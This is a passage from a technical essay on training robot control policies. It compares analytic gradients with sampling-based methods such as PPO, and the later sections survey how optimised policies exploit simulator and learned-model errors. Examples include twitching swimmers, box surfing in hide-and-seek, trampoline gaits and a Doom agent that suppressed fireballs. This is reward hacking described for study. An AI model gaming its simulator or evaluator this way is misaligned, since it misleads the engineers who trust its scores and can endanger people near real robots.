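From Lu and Chen's figures, we can calculate that PPO, which simulated 98,304 steps per update, took about 1.25 microseconds per step and needed 14 billion steps to reach 0.721. By the same calculation, VMimic took about 1.8 microseconds per step and needed about 51 million steps. VMimic used 280 times fewer steps, but each took 1.4 times as long, which gives the 200-fold difference in time.

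Training with analytic gradients can easily take longer than training with sampling. On MuJoCo Warp, simulating a step and computing its gradient takes 3.4 times as long as simulating the step alone. If simulation dominates the training time, analytic gradients are therefore faster only when sampling needs more than 3.4 times as many steps. In Deng's experiments, this was true only of the arm task.

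The choice of simulator can matter more than the backward pass. Suppose PPO can use a fast engine without derivatives that steps 4,096 robots in 1.2 milliseconds, while the only engine with derivatives takes 21 milliseconds. The analytic method then needs about 17 times fewer steps to train as quickly as PPO. If PPO trains a good policy in five minutes, even a tenfold speed-up saves less time than an engineer would spend checking the derivatives.

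A policy that sees camera images needs a new image at every step, whether it is trained with analytic gradients or sampling. If rendering takes most of the time, differentiating the physics adds little to the time per step, so a small reduction in the number of steps is enough to make analytic gradients faster overall.

### Sparse rewards

Motion tracking rewards the robot at every step, but many other tasks give a reward only on success. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) illustrates the problem with such rewards using a car that is moving at 10 metres per second and has to stop between 10 and 20 metres ahead. With a constant deceleration a, it stops after 50/a metres, so any a between 2.5 and 5 metres per second squared succeeds. The reward is 1 inside this range and 0 outside it, so its derivative is zero both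 inside and outside, however far the car stops from the target.

One way to soften the reward is to replace each yes-or-no condition g > 0 with the probability 1/(1 + exp(−g)). Suppose g is the signed distance in metres between the stopping point and the edge of the grass, negative when the car stops too far. A car that stops 0.8 metres too far then gets about 0.3 instead of 0. The slope is about 0.2 per metre there, 0.007 at 5 metres too far, and about 10⁻¹³ at 30 metres. Softening therefore helps near the boundary but gives no useful direction to a policy that is far from success.

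Bozkurt and colleagues tested this idea on a cart-pole and three legged robots, which had to stay upright, speed up and then stop. They ran each method five times per robot on an RTX 2080 graphics card, using settings that earlier researchers had tuned. With softened rewards, SHAC and AHAC learned faster than PPO and SAC on all four robots. On Hopper, SHAC and AHAC needed 20 million steps, compared with 100 million for PPO.

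With the original all-or-nothing rewards, SHAC and AHAC mostly did worse than PPO and SAC, and found no reasonable policy for two of the legged robots. PPO and SAC performed equally well with either reward. SHAC's critic learns from reward values, so its gradient can be nonzero even where the reward's gradient is zero. In principle, the critic can therefore still guide SHAC, but this wasn't enough in these experiments.

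Sampling alone doesn't solve the problem of sparse rewards, because it also needs some rollouts to succeed. If one rollout in 1,000 succeeds, a batch of 4,096 contains about four successes, and PPO can make the actions that led to them more likely. If one in a million succeeds, most batches contain none, and the sampled gradient is zero too. Fast simulation helps, since NablaEngine's forward speed of 3.3 million steps per second allows a million rollouts of 200 steps in about a minute. But one success per minute is very little to learn from, so engineers often have to start some rollouts close to the goal, provide demonstrations or add intermediate rewards.

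Delayed rewards cause another problem. In Lu and Chen's setup, a 64-step window lasts 1.28 seconds, so later rewards affect the policy only through the critic. They acknowledge that derivatives may not be worthwhile when the reward is seconds away.

Ending a rollout when the robot falls also makes the return discontinuous. VMimic adds a penalty that rises smoothly as the robot approaches the termination limits, so the gradient can steer the policy away from a fall before it happens. In an earlier version, removing this penalty and the rest of the special handling of falls changed the score by at most 0.01. The other rewards already encouraged the robot to stay upright.

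### Local optima and noise

A correct gradient with little variance can still lead to a poor policy. Suppose a weak motor has to swing a pendulum upright. Pushing directly towards the top lifts it partway, where it stalls. To get higher, the motor first has to swing the pendulum the other way, but pushing slightly more in that direction lowers the reward. Pushing directly towards the top is therefore a local optimum, better than all similar policies but worse than some very different ones.

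*Leveraging Reward Gradients For Reinforcement Learning in Differentiable Physics Simulations* (Gillen and Byl, 2022) reports many such optima for the Acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint. The Acrobot touches nothing, so contact doesn't cause them.

Noise helps because it makes the policy try behaviours beyond the nearest peak in the return, but the noise has to be large enough to smooth that peak away. If the return has a regular ripple with wavelength L, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of L/10 leaves 82% of the ripple's height, while a standard deviation of L/2 leaves less than 1%.

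Whether the noise is added to the actions or to the policy's weights also matters. Suppose each action changes a cart's speed, and we add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second to each of 100 actions. The changes partly cancel, so the final speed varies by only about 1 metre per second. A change in the policy's weights that adds 0.1 metres per second to every action changes the final speed by 10 metres per second. Perturbing the weights can therefore produce new behaviours, such as a full backswing, that independent action noise would almost never produce.

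Analytic gradients can benefit from noise too. With little noise, an accurate gradient simply leads to the nearest peak.

Gillen and Byl combined random search with analytic gradients. Their program randomly perturbs the policy's weights to create a set of candidates, improves each one with gradients, and averages the weights of the best. It then draws new candidates around this average, with a spread that matches how much the best candidates' weights differ. The table shows the average Acrobot scores over eight runs.

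| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random search with analytic gradients | 3,053 |
| Best of several parallel analytic-gradient runs | 2,456 |
| Analytic gradients as implemented in Brax | 1,949 |
| Random search without gradients | 626 |
| PPO | 405 |
| SAC | 359 |

The best policy from Brax's PPO implementation never balanced the Acrobot, while the best policy from the combined method did. But PPO nearly matched the combined method on a similar task, a double pendulum attached to a cart, scoring 4,249 points to 4,295.

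Derivatives can also be used for just one part of training. *First-order Sobolev Reinforcement Learning* (Schramm, Perrin-Gilbert and Carpentier, 2025) uses them only to train SAC's critic, by requiring the slopes of its predictions to match slopes calculated with the simulator. This uses the derivative of one step at a time, which avoids a long product of Jacobians that could explode. Over five runs on Ant, the critic learned faster at first than without derivatives, but the final returns were about the same.

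### A decision procedure

Once the simulator's derivatives have passed the checks described earlier, a few measurements before a long training run can usually determine whether to use analytic gradients or sampling. The thresholds below are rules of thumb that no study has tested.

1. **Reward density.** Run the untrained policy a few thousand times. Record how often the reward has a useful slope and how many rollouts succeed. If the slope is zero in more than about 90% of steps, try a smoother reward. If a smoother reward would change the task too much, use sampling. If no rollout succeeds either, change the starting states or add demonstrations first.
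2. **Gradient growth.** Estimate how many steps pass between an action and the rewards it affects. Plot the median and the largest gradients over that many steps. If the median stays within a factor of about 100, analytic gradients are worth trying, with per-sample clipping if only the largest ones grow. If the median grows much more, shorten the window and rely more on the critic, or use sampling.
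3. **Contact stiffness.** Make contact stiff enough that trained policies also work in a second simulator, and repeat the plot. Then check the average analytic gradient against finite differences of the average return. If they disagree, mix the two estimators or use sampling.
4. **Cost.** Time one full update of each method and divide by the number of simulated steps it uses. The ratio is the reduction in steps that analytic gradients have to achieve.
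5. **Trial runs.** If the choice is still open, train with both methods for the same time, with the same effort spent on tuning and at least three random seeds each. Score the policies in a simulator that neither method trained in.

If the simulator has no derivatives but the reward is dense, a learned model can supply the gradients for these tests.

### Drone flight

Suppose a drone has to follow a moving target, and the reward at each step falls smoothly as the drone gets farther from it. The reward has a useful slope almost everywhere, so the first measurement favours analytic gradients.

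Gradient growth should also be moderate. If the drone's rotation speed changes by 1 radian per second, its tilt changes in proportion to time t, and its position changes by about 9.8t³/6 metres while the tilt is small. This gives 1.6 metres after one second and 13 metres after two. The sensitivity therefore grows eightfold in the extra second, whereas exponential growth by a factor of 1.1 per step, at 50 steps per second, would have multiplied it by 117. Normal flight involves no contact, so stiffness isn't a concern.

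The choice also depends on how long the gradients take to compute. If a step with its gradient takes three times as long as a step alone, the savings Deng found on smooth tasks would mostly disappear. For a drone that reads its position directly from sensors, PPO may train fast enough to be the simpler choice. Analytic gradients are more attractive if the drone flies by camera, where rendering takes most of the computation time, or if engineers have to retrain the policy many times. A window of one to two seconds with a critic is a reasonable starting point. If the drone earns a bonus only for passing through a gate, a reward for approaching the gate's centre has to replace or supplement that bonus.

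### Picking up an object

Suppose a robot hand earns a reward of 1 if it lifts an object by 20 centimetres within four seconds, and 0 otherwise. The derivative of this reward is zero in every rollout, including the successful ones. If none of 10,000 rollouts succeeds, PPO has no learning signal either. Starting some rollouts with the fingers already around the object might raise the success rate to 2%. A batch of 4,096 would then contain about 80 successes, which is enough for PPO to start learning.

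A denser reward, such as one for moving the hand towards the object and one for the object's height, would make the analytic gradient nonzero, although the height doesn't depend on the actions until the fingers touch the object. But four seconds is 200 steps at 50 steps per second, about three times VMimic's window, and many of these steps involve stiff contact. Whether the fingers grip or slip can decide the outcome, so even a low-variance gradient may point in the wrong direction.

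PPO is therefore the better choice for learning to grasp. Once the hand holds the object reliably, the contacts change less and engineers can repeat the measurements. Analytic gradients may then help refine the lift, for example by making it smoother or reducing the force it uses.

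## How policies exploit errors in hand-written simulators

Analytic gradients and sampling both train a policy to earn a high return in simulation, whether that return comes from good control or from errors in the simulator. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues warn in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2026) that a policy relying on such errors can endanger a real robot and the people around it.

### The selection effect

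Suppose 1,000 policies would perform equally well on the real robot. The simulated return of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 unit. These errors average out to zero across policies, but if we choose the policy with the highest simulated return, we choose the one with the largest error. The simulator overestimates that policy's return by about 3.2 units on average. The average overestimate is about 1.5 units with 10 policies and 4.9 units with a million.

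*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) calls this the "optimizer's curse", a term it traces to Smith and Winkler (2006). Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to robots under the name "simulation optimization bias". Let Ĵ(θ) be the estimated return of a policy with weights θ, in simulators whose masses, friction and other settings contain random errors. Let J(θ) be the average of Ĵ(θ) over those errors. Then

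average of [max Ĵ(θ)] ≥ max J(θ)

Let θ* be the policy with the highest J. The maximum of Ĵ is at least Ĵ(θ*), and the average of Ĵ(θ*) is J(θ*). The best simulated return is therefore too optimistic on average, even if the estimate for each policy is unbiased.

Selection can still be useful if the policies differ in quality. Suppose their true returns also vary with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The best-looking of 1,000 policies then appears to be 4.6 units above average but is really 2.3 above. If the simulator's errors are half as large, that policy appears to be 3.6 units above average but is really 2.9 above.

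A single bug can raise a policy's score more than any real improvement, so assuming normally distributed errors understates the danger. If one policy in 10,000 triggers a bug that adds 100 units to its score, a search through 1,000 random policies has about a 10% chance of finding such a policy, while a search through 100,000 will almost certainly find one and select it. Training also builds each policy on earlier ones instead of drawing them independently. Once a policy gains slightly from an error, later updates can exploit it further, turning an accidental twitch into a way of moving.

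*Examining the simulation-to-reality gap of a wheel loader digging in deformable terrain* (Aoshima and Servin, 2024) divides simulator errors into model errors (such as missing or oversimplified physics), numerical errors (such as time steps that are too long) and implementation mistakes. Researchers have documented exploits of all three.

### Integration errors and missed collisions

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. His program repeatedly copied the best-scoring creatures with random changes to their bodies and controllers. When he rewarded swimming, some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly and moved through the water at unrealistic speeds, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018).

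The simulator advanced time with the simple Euler method, which assumes that velocities and forces stay constant during each step. This can create energy from nothing, especially in fast motion. For a weight on a frictionless spring, each Euler step multiplies the energy by

1 + ω²h²

where h is the length of the step and ω is 2π times the number of oscillations per second. With steps of 1 ms, a weight that swings once per second gains 4% more energy each second. A weight that swings ten times per second ends each second with about 50 times as much energy as it had at the start. Rapid twitching therefore gave the creatures free propulsion.

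Sims also found a fault in the collision code when he rewarded jumping. The fault threw creatures into the air when they knocked the corners of two body parts together in a certain way. After he repaired such faults, the creatures evolved other ways of moving that obeyed the simulated physics.

Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computation, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, on the assumption that these were more stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. The time steps were then so long that the robots' lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them out with a strong upward force. This made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

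A longer time step lets a falling cell sink deeper into the ground before the simulator pushes it out, so the robot can gain more energy. A cell falling at 2 metres per second travels 2 mm in a 1 ms step, but 2 cm in a 10 ms step. If the force that pushes it out behaves like a spring, the stored energy is proportional to the square of the depth, so the longer step can supply up to 100 times as much. To prevent this, Cheney and colleagues added damping at the ground, raised the minimum size of the robots and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

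In these cases the strange motion was easy to see, but Robert Feldt had only a suspicious score to alert him when he evolved a controller for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected a difficult search, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He found no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, so he examined the physics. Some solutions produced forces too large for the computer's number format, and the stored values wrapped around to zero. The simulator therefore scored a destructive landing as a perfectly gentle one.

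### Ramps through walls and box surfing

The best-known cases from reinforcement learning come from a game of hide-and-seek. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) trained two teams with PPO in MuJoCo. At each step, hiders earned a reward of 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and seekers earned the opposite. Both teams could grab boxes and ramps and lock them in place. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in using ramps.

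Some hiders then learned to get rid of the ramps. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how these hiders pushed a ramp into a corner of the play area at just the right angle, and it passed through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. Solid objects can't do this, but MuJoCo's soft contact model lets bodies overlap slightly under pressure, which probably made it possible, although no published account traces the fault to a particular step of the solver. According to Packt Hub, seekers also found a contact exploit, launching themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

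The seekers' other exploit, box surfing, relied on how the simulator moved the agents. The agents were spheres that moved by applying a force directly to themselves, even when they weren't touching the ground. A seeker could therefore climb onto a box, grab it and push itself forwards, carrying the box along underneath. A person on a real box couldn't do this, because they would have nothing outside the box to push against. The seekers surfed to the hiders' shelter and looked in from above, until the hiders learned to lock every box before the seekers could move.

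Box surfing appeared only after 380 million games, more than 200 million after the hiders learned to defend against ramps. Baker and colleagues had expected that defence to be the last strategy. A policy that shows no sign of exploiting its simulator may therefore start to do so if training continues.

The usual training statistics would have been a poor warning of box surfing. Baker and colleagues note that a team's reward doesn't necessarily change when it discovers a new skill, and box surfing raised the average movement of boxes only slightly. Someone has to watch the games to see that a seeker is riding a box across the floor.

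### Is the simulator wrong, or the reward?

A badly written reward can also let a policy score well without doing what its designers wanted. Sims first rewarded his land creatures for their average speed over ten seconds. They evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some added a somersault to travel farther. A real tower would also fall over, so the error was in the reward rather than the physics. Sims corrected it by letting the creatures settle before measuring their speed.

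Engineers can tell a bad reward from a simulator error by asking whether the behaviour would earn the same return if the simulator's physics were exact. The falling towers would, so the reward needs to change. The simulator needs to change in the case of the twitching swimmers, because exact physics would alter their return. Without this test, engineers could spend months improving a simulator and still have a bad reward.

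An early version of hide-and-seek falls between a badly specified task and a simulator error. The floor had no edges, and some hiders learned to pick up an object, hold it between themselves and the seekers, and run away forever. Running with a shield is physically possible, which suggests that the designers had specified the task badly. But the strategy also depended on a simulator error, because no real playground is infinite. Baker and colleagues changed both the simulator and the task, adding walls and a penalty of 10 for going too far outside the play area.

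Dharna and colleagues class this case as an environment flaw because the repair included a change to the environment. They class another case the same way, in which agents in the video game StarCraft II ran out of bounds and so handed control of their armies to the game's built-in AI. The designers changed the boundary, but Dharna and colleagues say they would have classed the case as a reward problem if the designers had added a penalty instead. A drawback of classifying cases by their repair is that the same fault can belong to either category. The test of exact physics classifies a fault by its cause, but it requires a clear idea of what the simulator is supposed to represent. For example, box surfing is an error if the agents represent robots with legs or wheels, but it could be one of the rules in a video game.

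### Do analytic gradients make exploitation worse?

None of the exploits described so far required derivatives of the simulator. Sims, Cheney and Feldt used evolution, and Baker and colleagues used PPO. An evolutionary method also produced an agent that stopped monsters from shooting in a learned model of the video game Doom. Muratore and colleagues expect any optimiser to exploit a simulator's imperfections.

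There is also a theoretical reason to expect analytic and sampled gradients to push the policy towards the same exploits. The simulated return equals the true return plus the simulator's error, so its slope is the sum of their slopes. In a simulation without jumps, both kinds of gradient have the same average, including the part that comes from the error.

Analytic gradients and sampling may lead policies to different exploits. The overflow in the aircraft simulation and the collision bug that launched Sims's creatures cause sudden jumps in the return. An analytic gradient doesn't reflect such jumps, but sampling can find them when a random action triggers the bug. Ground that is slightly too springy changes the return smoothly, so an analytic gradient should lead to that exploit in fewer samples, just as it does with a real improvement. No experiment has tested these predictions directly.

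The stronger reason for concern is that engineers often make contact less accurate to obtain usable derivatives. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion via Differentiable Simulation*, Schwarke, Klemm and colleagues (2024) used SHAC to train a four-legged robot with several contact models. The softest, a spring with weak damping, produced the highest reward but let the robot sink deepest into the ground. The robot had learned to bounce as if on a trampoline. When they ran one of these policies with hard contact, the robot lost its balance and fell within a few time steps.

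The spring had a stiffness of 12,000 newtons per metre. If a foot presses on it with 300 newtons, it sinks 2.5 cm and the ground stores 3.75 joules. Under four such feet, the ground stores 15 joules, enough to raise a 30-kilogram robot by about 5 cm from its lowest point. A hard floor would return almost none of this energy. Schwarke and colleagues could not simply make the spring stiffer to remove the error that the policy exploited, because they needed analytic gradients, and these grew out of control with a stiffer spring.

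Softened contact can also apply forces at a distance, as in Schwarke and colleagues' sigmoid model. With a stiffness setting κ of 50, the simulator applies 38% of the contact impulse to a foot 1 cm above the ground, compared with 5% at κ = 300.

How much this matters depends on the robot. Schwarke and colleagues found that policies for their four-legged robot, trained with κ = 100, still worked with hard contact. But the humanoid that Aditya and colleagues trained with the same contact model and setting usually fell after transfer to MuJoCo. They point out that humanoids have smaller margins of stability. The humanoid's falls are weaker evidence of exploitation than the trampoline jumps, because they show that the policies depended on soft ground but not that soft ground had raised their return.

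*DiffContact* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this source of error by softening contact only in the backward pass. The simulator computes every next state with hard contact, and a softened version provides the derivatives. The gradient may lead the policy to try pushing against ground that the foot isn't touching, but this earns no return because the rollout uses hard contact. For the same reason, Paulus and colleagues use their artificial forces at a distance only when computing the gradient. Kim and colleagues needed 108 seconds and 100,000 simulated control steps to train a policy that makes a 45-kilogram four-legged robot trot. The policy then worked on the physical robot without further training, including when people pushed the robot and when it walked over debris.

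This suggests that engineers can get useful gradients without softening the simulated motion. But the policy can still exploit other errors in the forward simulation. For example, RaiSim, which Kim and colleagues used for training, can deviate from the standard law of friction when a foot slides.

### Direct comparisons

To find out whether analytic gradients make exploitation worse, researchers would have to train policies with both methods in the same simulator, stop at the same simulated return, and measure how much each policy loses in a more accurate simulator or on a real robot. Stopping at the same return is important because a method that optimises further has more opportunity to exploit errors, whatever kind of gradient it uses. No published study appears to have done this. Four come close:

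| Study | What it compared | Why it doesn't settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Schwarke and colleagues | SHAC and PPO, with nearly equal final rewards | Used only hard contact for this comparison, so PPO never had the chance to learn trampoline jumps |
| Bagajo and colleagues | SHAC and PPO in the same smoothed simulator | Changed the rewards and the robot's simulated inertia for SHAC |
| Kim and colleagues | Analytic gradients and PPO in the same simulator with the same cost | Measured learning speed and simulated performance, not the loss after transfer |
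| Aditya and colleagues | SHAC with bundled gradients and PPO after transfer to MuJoCo | Reported tracking errors only after transfer |

The second study, *DiffSim2Real* (Bagajo, Schwarke and colleagues, 2024), is the closest. The researchers first trained policies with PPO in their smoothed simulator, and these also worked in a second simulator with hard contact. They then trained with SHAC, and the resulting policy worked on a physical four-legged robot, ANYmal D. But SHAC found a reasonable way of walking only after they had simplified the robot's inertia, which made the simulator less accurate. Changing a simulator to get good gradients can therefore introduce errors outside the contact model too.

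Policies can exploit simulator errors without using derivatives, and there is no evidence so far that following derivatives is more dangerous in itself. But softening a simulator to obtain derivatives can create new errors, and in at least one experiment a policy exploited such an error.

### How often exploitation happens

Collections of anecdotes can't show how often policies exploit simulator errors, because nobody counted the training runs in which nothing unusual happened. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and published 32 of them. Dharna and colleagues present 26 more. The two collections also share authors and a method of selection, so the second doesn't independently confirm that such cases are common.

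Reported examples could overstate or understate how often policies exploit simulator errors. Researchers remember a robot that flies into the air, but they may never notice a policy that gains 3% from slightly incorrect friction. OpenAI, where Baker and colleagues worked, writes that agents exploit their environment or its physics "quite often", but gives no rate. It describes one of its own examples, in which hiders ran away forever, as rare.

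A policy optimised in an inaccurate simulator doesn't always perform much worse in a more accurate one. Aoshima and Servin optimised a controller for a wheel loader, a vehicle that scoops up soil, in a fast simulator and then tested it in a much more detailed one. The two simulators differed by about 15%, but the controller's performance fell by only 5%. The drop in performance depends on whether the policy relies on the parts of the physics that are wrong, which an overall measure of the simulator's accuracy doesn't show.

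## How policies exploit errors in learned models

A learned model can be badly wrong in any state that its training data don't cover, which gives a policy more errors to exploit than most hand-written simulators do. Such errors are almost impossible to rule out in theory, but in practice some policies trained on short rollouts hardly exploited them. Others learned to rely on errors such as fireballs that never formed or grasps that never happened.

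### The Doom agent

In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs across a room. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

For "World Models", Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random actions. One neural network learned to compress each image into a short list of numbers. A second network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps in a hidden state, learned to predict the next list and whether the agent would die. They then used an evolutionary method to train a small controller entirely inside this learned model.

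In early experiments, the controller learned to move so that the monsters never fired during some rollouts. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear, which is impossible in the real game. The controller also received the model's hidden state as an input. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory, which makes errors easier to find.

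They made the model more random so that it would be harder to exploit. The model predicts probabilities for several possible next states, and a setting called the temperature, τ, controls how randomly the program chooses among them. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games.

| Temperature τ | Average score inside the model | Average score in the real game |
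|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random actions scored 210 in the real game, and the best earlier entry on a public leaderboard scored 820. At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers were nearly perfect inside the model but no better than random actions in the real game. At τ = 1.15, the controller survived longer in the real game than in the model.

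The failure at τ = 0.1 came mainly from the model, not the controller. A longer version of the paper, *World Models* (2018), explains that the monsters in this model never fired, whatever the agent did. Programs usually apply a temperature by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling. A 10% chance of a fireball then becomes about 13% at τ = 1.15, 1.2% at τ = 0.5 and three in ten billion at τ = 0.1. Without fireballs, every controller survives, so training has no basis for preferring one over another.

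Raising the temperature brings the fireballs back and also disrupts exploits that need a precise sequence of events. Suppose a trick works only if 20 predictions in a row turn out a certain way. If each does so with 90% probability, the trick works about 12% of the time, and at 80% it works about 1% of the time. Dodging a fireball works for many different sequences, so it remains worthwhile.

Too much randomness made the simulated game so hard that the real score fell again at τ = 1.30. Ha and Schmidhuber had to test policies in the real game to find the best temperature, because the scores inside the model were highest where the real scores were lowest.

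### Errors where data are scarce

Ha and Schmidhuber attribute this kind of exploitation to policies that visit states unlike those in the training data, where the model is wrong. Optimisation favours such policies. Suppose 900 policies stay close to the data, where the model's error in predicting their returns has a standard deviation of 0.1 units, and 100 policies leave the data, where the standard deviation is 1 unit. If all 1,000 are equally good, the model overestimates the highest-rated policy near the data by about 0.3 units and the highest-rated one away from the data by about 2.5 units. The optimiser therefore almost always chooses one of the 100, and would do so even if those policies were really 1 unit worse than the others.

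In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), Janner, Fu and colleagues trained a model on data from one policy, continued to optimise the policy, and tested the model on each new version of the policy without retraining the model. The model's error rose as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. With more training data, the error started lower and rose more slowly.

The equations for free motion in a hand-written simulator apply equally well to a walking robot and to one doing a somersault. This gives the simulator an advantage over a network trained only on walking, whose predictions may not hold for somersaults.

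### Two policies in the wrong order

Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, define exploitation by how a model ranks policies. Let J(π) be the average discounted return of a policy π in the real system, and Ĵ(π) its return in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, with

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

A model that overrates every policy by 100 units is not exploitable by this definition, because the policy with the highest predicted return is still the best one. A very accurate model can be exploitable if it ranks two policies with similar returns in the wrong order. The Doom model without fireballs is useless, but if it gives every policy the same score, it isn't exploitable because it never ranks a worse policy above a better one.

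The main theorem covers any set that contains a policy and all sufficiently small variations of it, such as the set of all stochastic policies. On such a set, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it gives all policies the same return or ranks them exactly as the real system does.

The argument uses the gradients of the real return J and the predicted return Ĵ with respect to the policy. Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities. J rises fastest in the direction (1, 0), and Ĵ in the direction (0.99, 0.14), about 8 degrees away. Moving the policy along (0.1, −1) raises J at a rate of 0.1 but lowers Ĵ at a rate of 0.04. A small step forwards and a small step backwards along this line therefore give two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. A model avoids such reversals only if the gradients of Ĵ and J point in the same direction for every policy. Bhamidipaty and colleagues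 prove that the two returns then rank all policies identically.

Searching only among good policies doesn't help, because the theorem also applies to the set of all policies whose return is within a fixed distance of the best. A model may happen to rank a short list of candidate policies correctly, but no known simple condition guarantees this.

A wrong reward function can have the same effect as a wrong model. Skalse and colleagues proved a similar theorem for rewards in 2022. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that whenever a wrong model reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward function would also reverse it in a correct model. However, a wrong model can't always reproduce the effect of a wrong reward function. For example, if the reward depends only on the action and the policies ignore the state, errors in predicting the state can't change the ranking.

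### The safe horizon

Since small reversals are unavoidable, Bhamidipaty and colleagues also ask when large ones are impossible. They call a model ε-exploitable if the two policies differ by more than a tolerance ε in both comparisons, in opposite directions. For rewards between 0 and 1, they calculate a safe horizon:

H = ½ · [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

Here δ is the model error, the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states for any state and action. The model is not ε-exploitable if the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most H.

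With a tolerance of 1 and a model error of 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20, so H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps, which corresponds to a discount factor γ of about 0.91. Earning the full reward at every step gives a return of 11, so the tolerance is about 9% of the highest possible return.

The formula comes from a limit on the difference between a policy's real and predicted returns. Writing h for the effective horizon, the difference is at most

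B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

If a model ranks two policies in the wrong order, and their returns differ by more than ε both in the model's predictions and in reality, then its errors for the two policies add up to more than 2ε. At least one of those errors must exceed ε, so such a reversal is impossible if B ≤ ε. With δ = 0.01, B is 1 at a horizon of 11 steps but about 50 at a horizon of 100, which is half the highest possible return. Keeping B at 1 over 100 steps would require a δ of about 0.0001.

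A simple system reaches this limit. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step until it falls. Stepping left is safe and stepping right causes a fall 1% of the time, but the model swaps the two. With an effective horizon of 11, always stepping left earns 11 and always stepping right earns 10, whereas the model predicts 10 for left and 11 for right.

The result is hard to apply to robots. Its proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, and δ is a poor measure of error for continuous positions. A deterministic model that predicts a position 1 mm off puts all its probability on the wrong state, so δ = 1 and the safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 is only two steps.

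The formula also assumes the worst case, so one badly modelled state can determine δ even if no sensible policy visits it. In four small examples with an effective horizon of 10, the largest reversals were 0, 0, 0.66 and 4.35, while the calculated limits ranged from 5.6 to 8.8.

Many reversals do little harm, since choosing a policy with a return of 99.9 over one with a return of 100 loses only 0.1. The theorem also shows only that reversed pairs exist, and training may never encounter them.

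### Short rollouts with little exploitation

Janner and colleagues looked for exploitation in their own method, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), and found little. MBPO runs the current policy inside the learned model for a few steps, starting from states recorded in the actual environment (the MuJoCo simulator in their experiments). It trains the policy on the predictions with soft actor-critic and regularly collects new data.

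For the one-legged robot Hopper, the trained policy's returns in the model and in the actual environment were highly correlated. The correlation alone is weak evidence against exploitation, because the total reward of a robot that keeps hopping rises steadily in both. For other robots, the model tended to underestimate the returns. This is stronger evidence, because exploitation would make the model overestimate them.

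On Hopper, MBPO did best when the rollout length grew from 1 to 15 steps during training, but single-step rollouts retained much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but produced worse policies, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

Spieler and Behnke also found only small differences between predicted and actual returns when they tested a version of Dream-MPC, which uses a learned model's gradients to improve short action sequences. They suggest that the short planning horizon helped, as did replanning at every step, which limits how long an error can influence the robot. They compared returns on only one task, swinging up the two-link Acrobot.

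These findings are consistent with the theorem. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that a model ranks some pair of policies wrongly, while the experiments measure whether the model overrated the policy that training produced. The conditions also differed from those in Doom, where the agent trained on rollouts of up to 2,100 steps in a model learned only from random play. MBPO starts each rollout from a recorded state and runs it for only a few steps, and it corrects the model with new data from the states the current policy visits.

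MBPO's short rollouts help mainly because they stay near recorded states, where the model is much more accurate than its worst-case error suggests. The safe horizon doesn't explain MBPO's success, because MBPO still maximises the long-term return, using a critic that learns from the model's predictions. Janner and colleagues derived their own worst-case guarantee, which is just as pessimistic. With γ = 0.99, a model error of 0.01 and no change in the policy, it allows the model to overestimate the return by 198 times the maximum reward, although no return can exceed 100 times that reward.

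Short rollouts also make the policy depend more on the critic, which can be wrong. Spieler and Behnke built on TD-MPC2, a planning method. On Dog Run, a task with a simulated four-legged robot, they found that TD-MPC2's critic overestimated returns early in training and underestimated them later. Accurate reward predictions over a few steps therefore don't show that the policy's predicted long-term return is accurate.

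Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* that a learned simulator may be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for optimising them. The reason is that the selection effect described earlier grows with the number of policies compared, and training compares far more of them than a final ranking does.

### Hallucinated grasps in video models

Some robots now use vision-language-action policies, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Trial and error on real robots is slow, so researchers have started to train these policies inside video models, which generate the images the camera would record after each action. A second network, the success classifier, gives a reward if the generated images appear to show the task completed.

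*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how policies can exploit such a model. The video may show the gripper closing around an object and lifting it when the real gripper would miss, and the classifier then rewards this false success. As in other learned models, these errors accumulate over a rollout and grow as training moves the policy away from the data.

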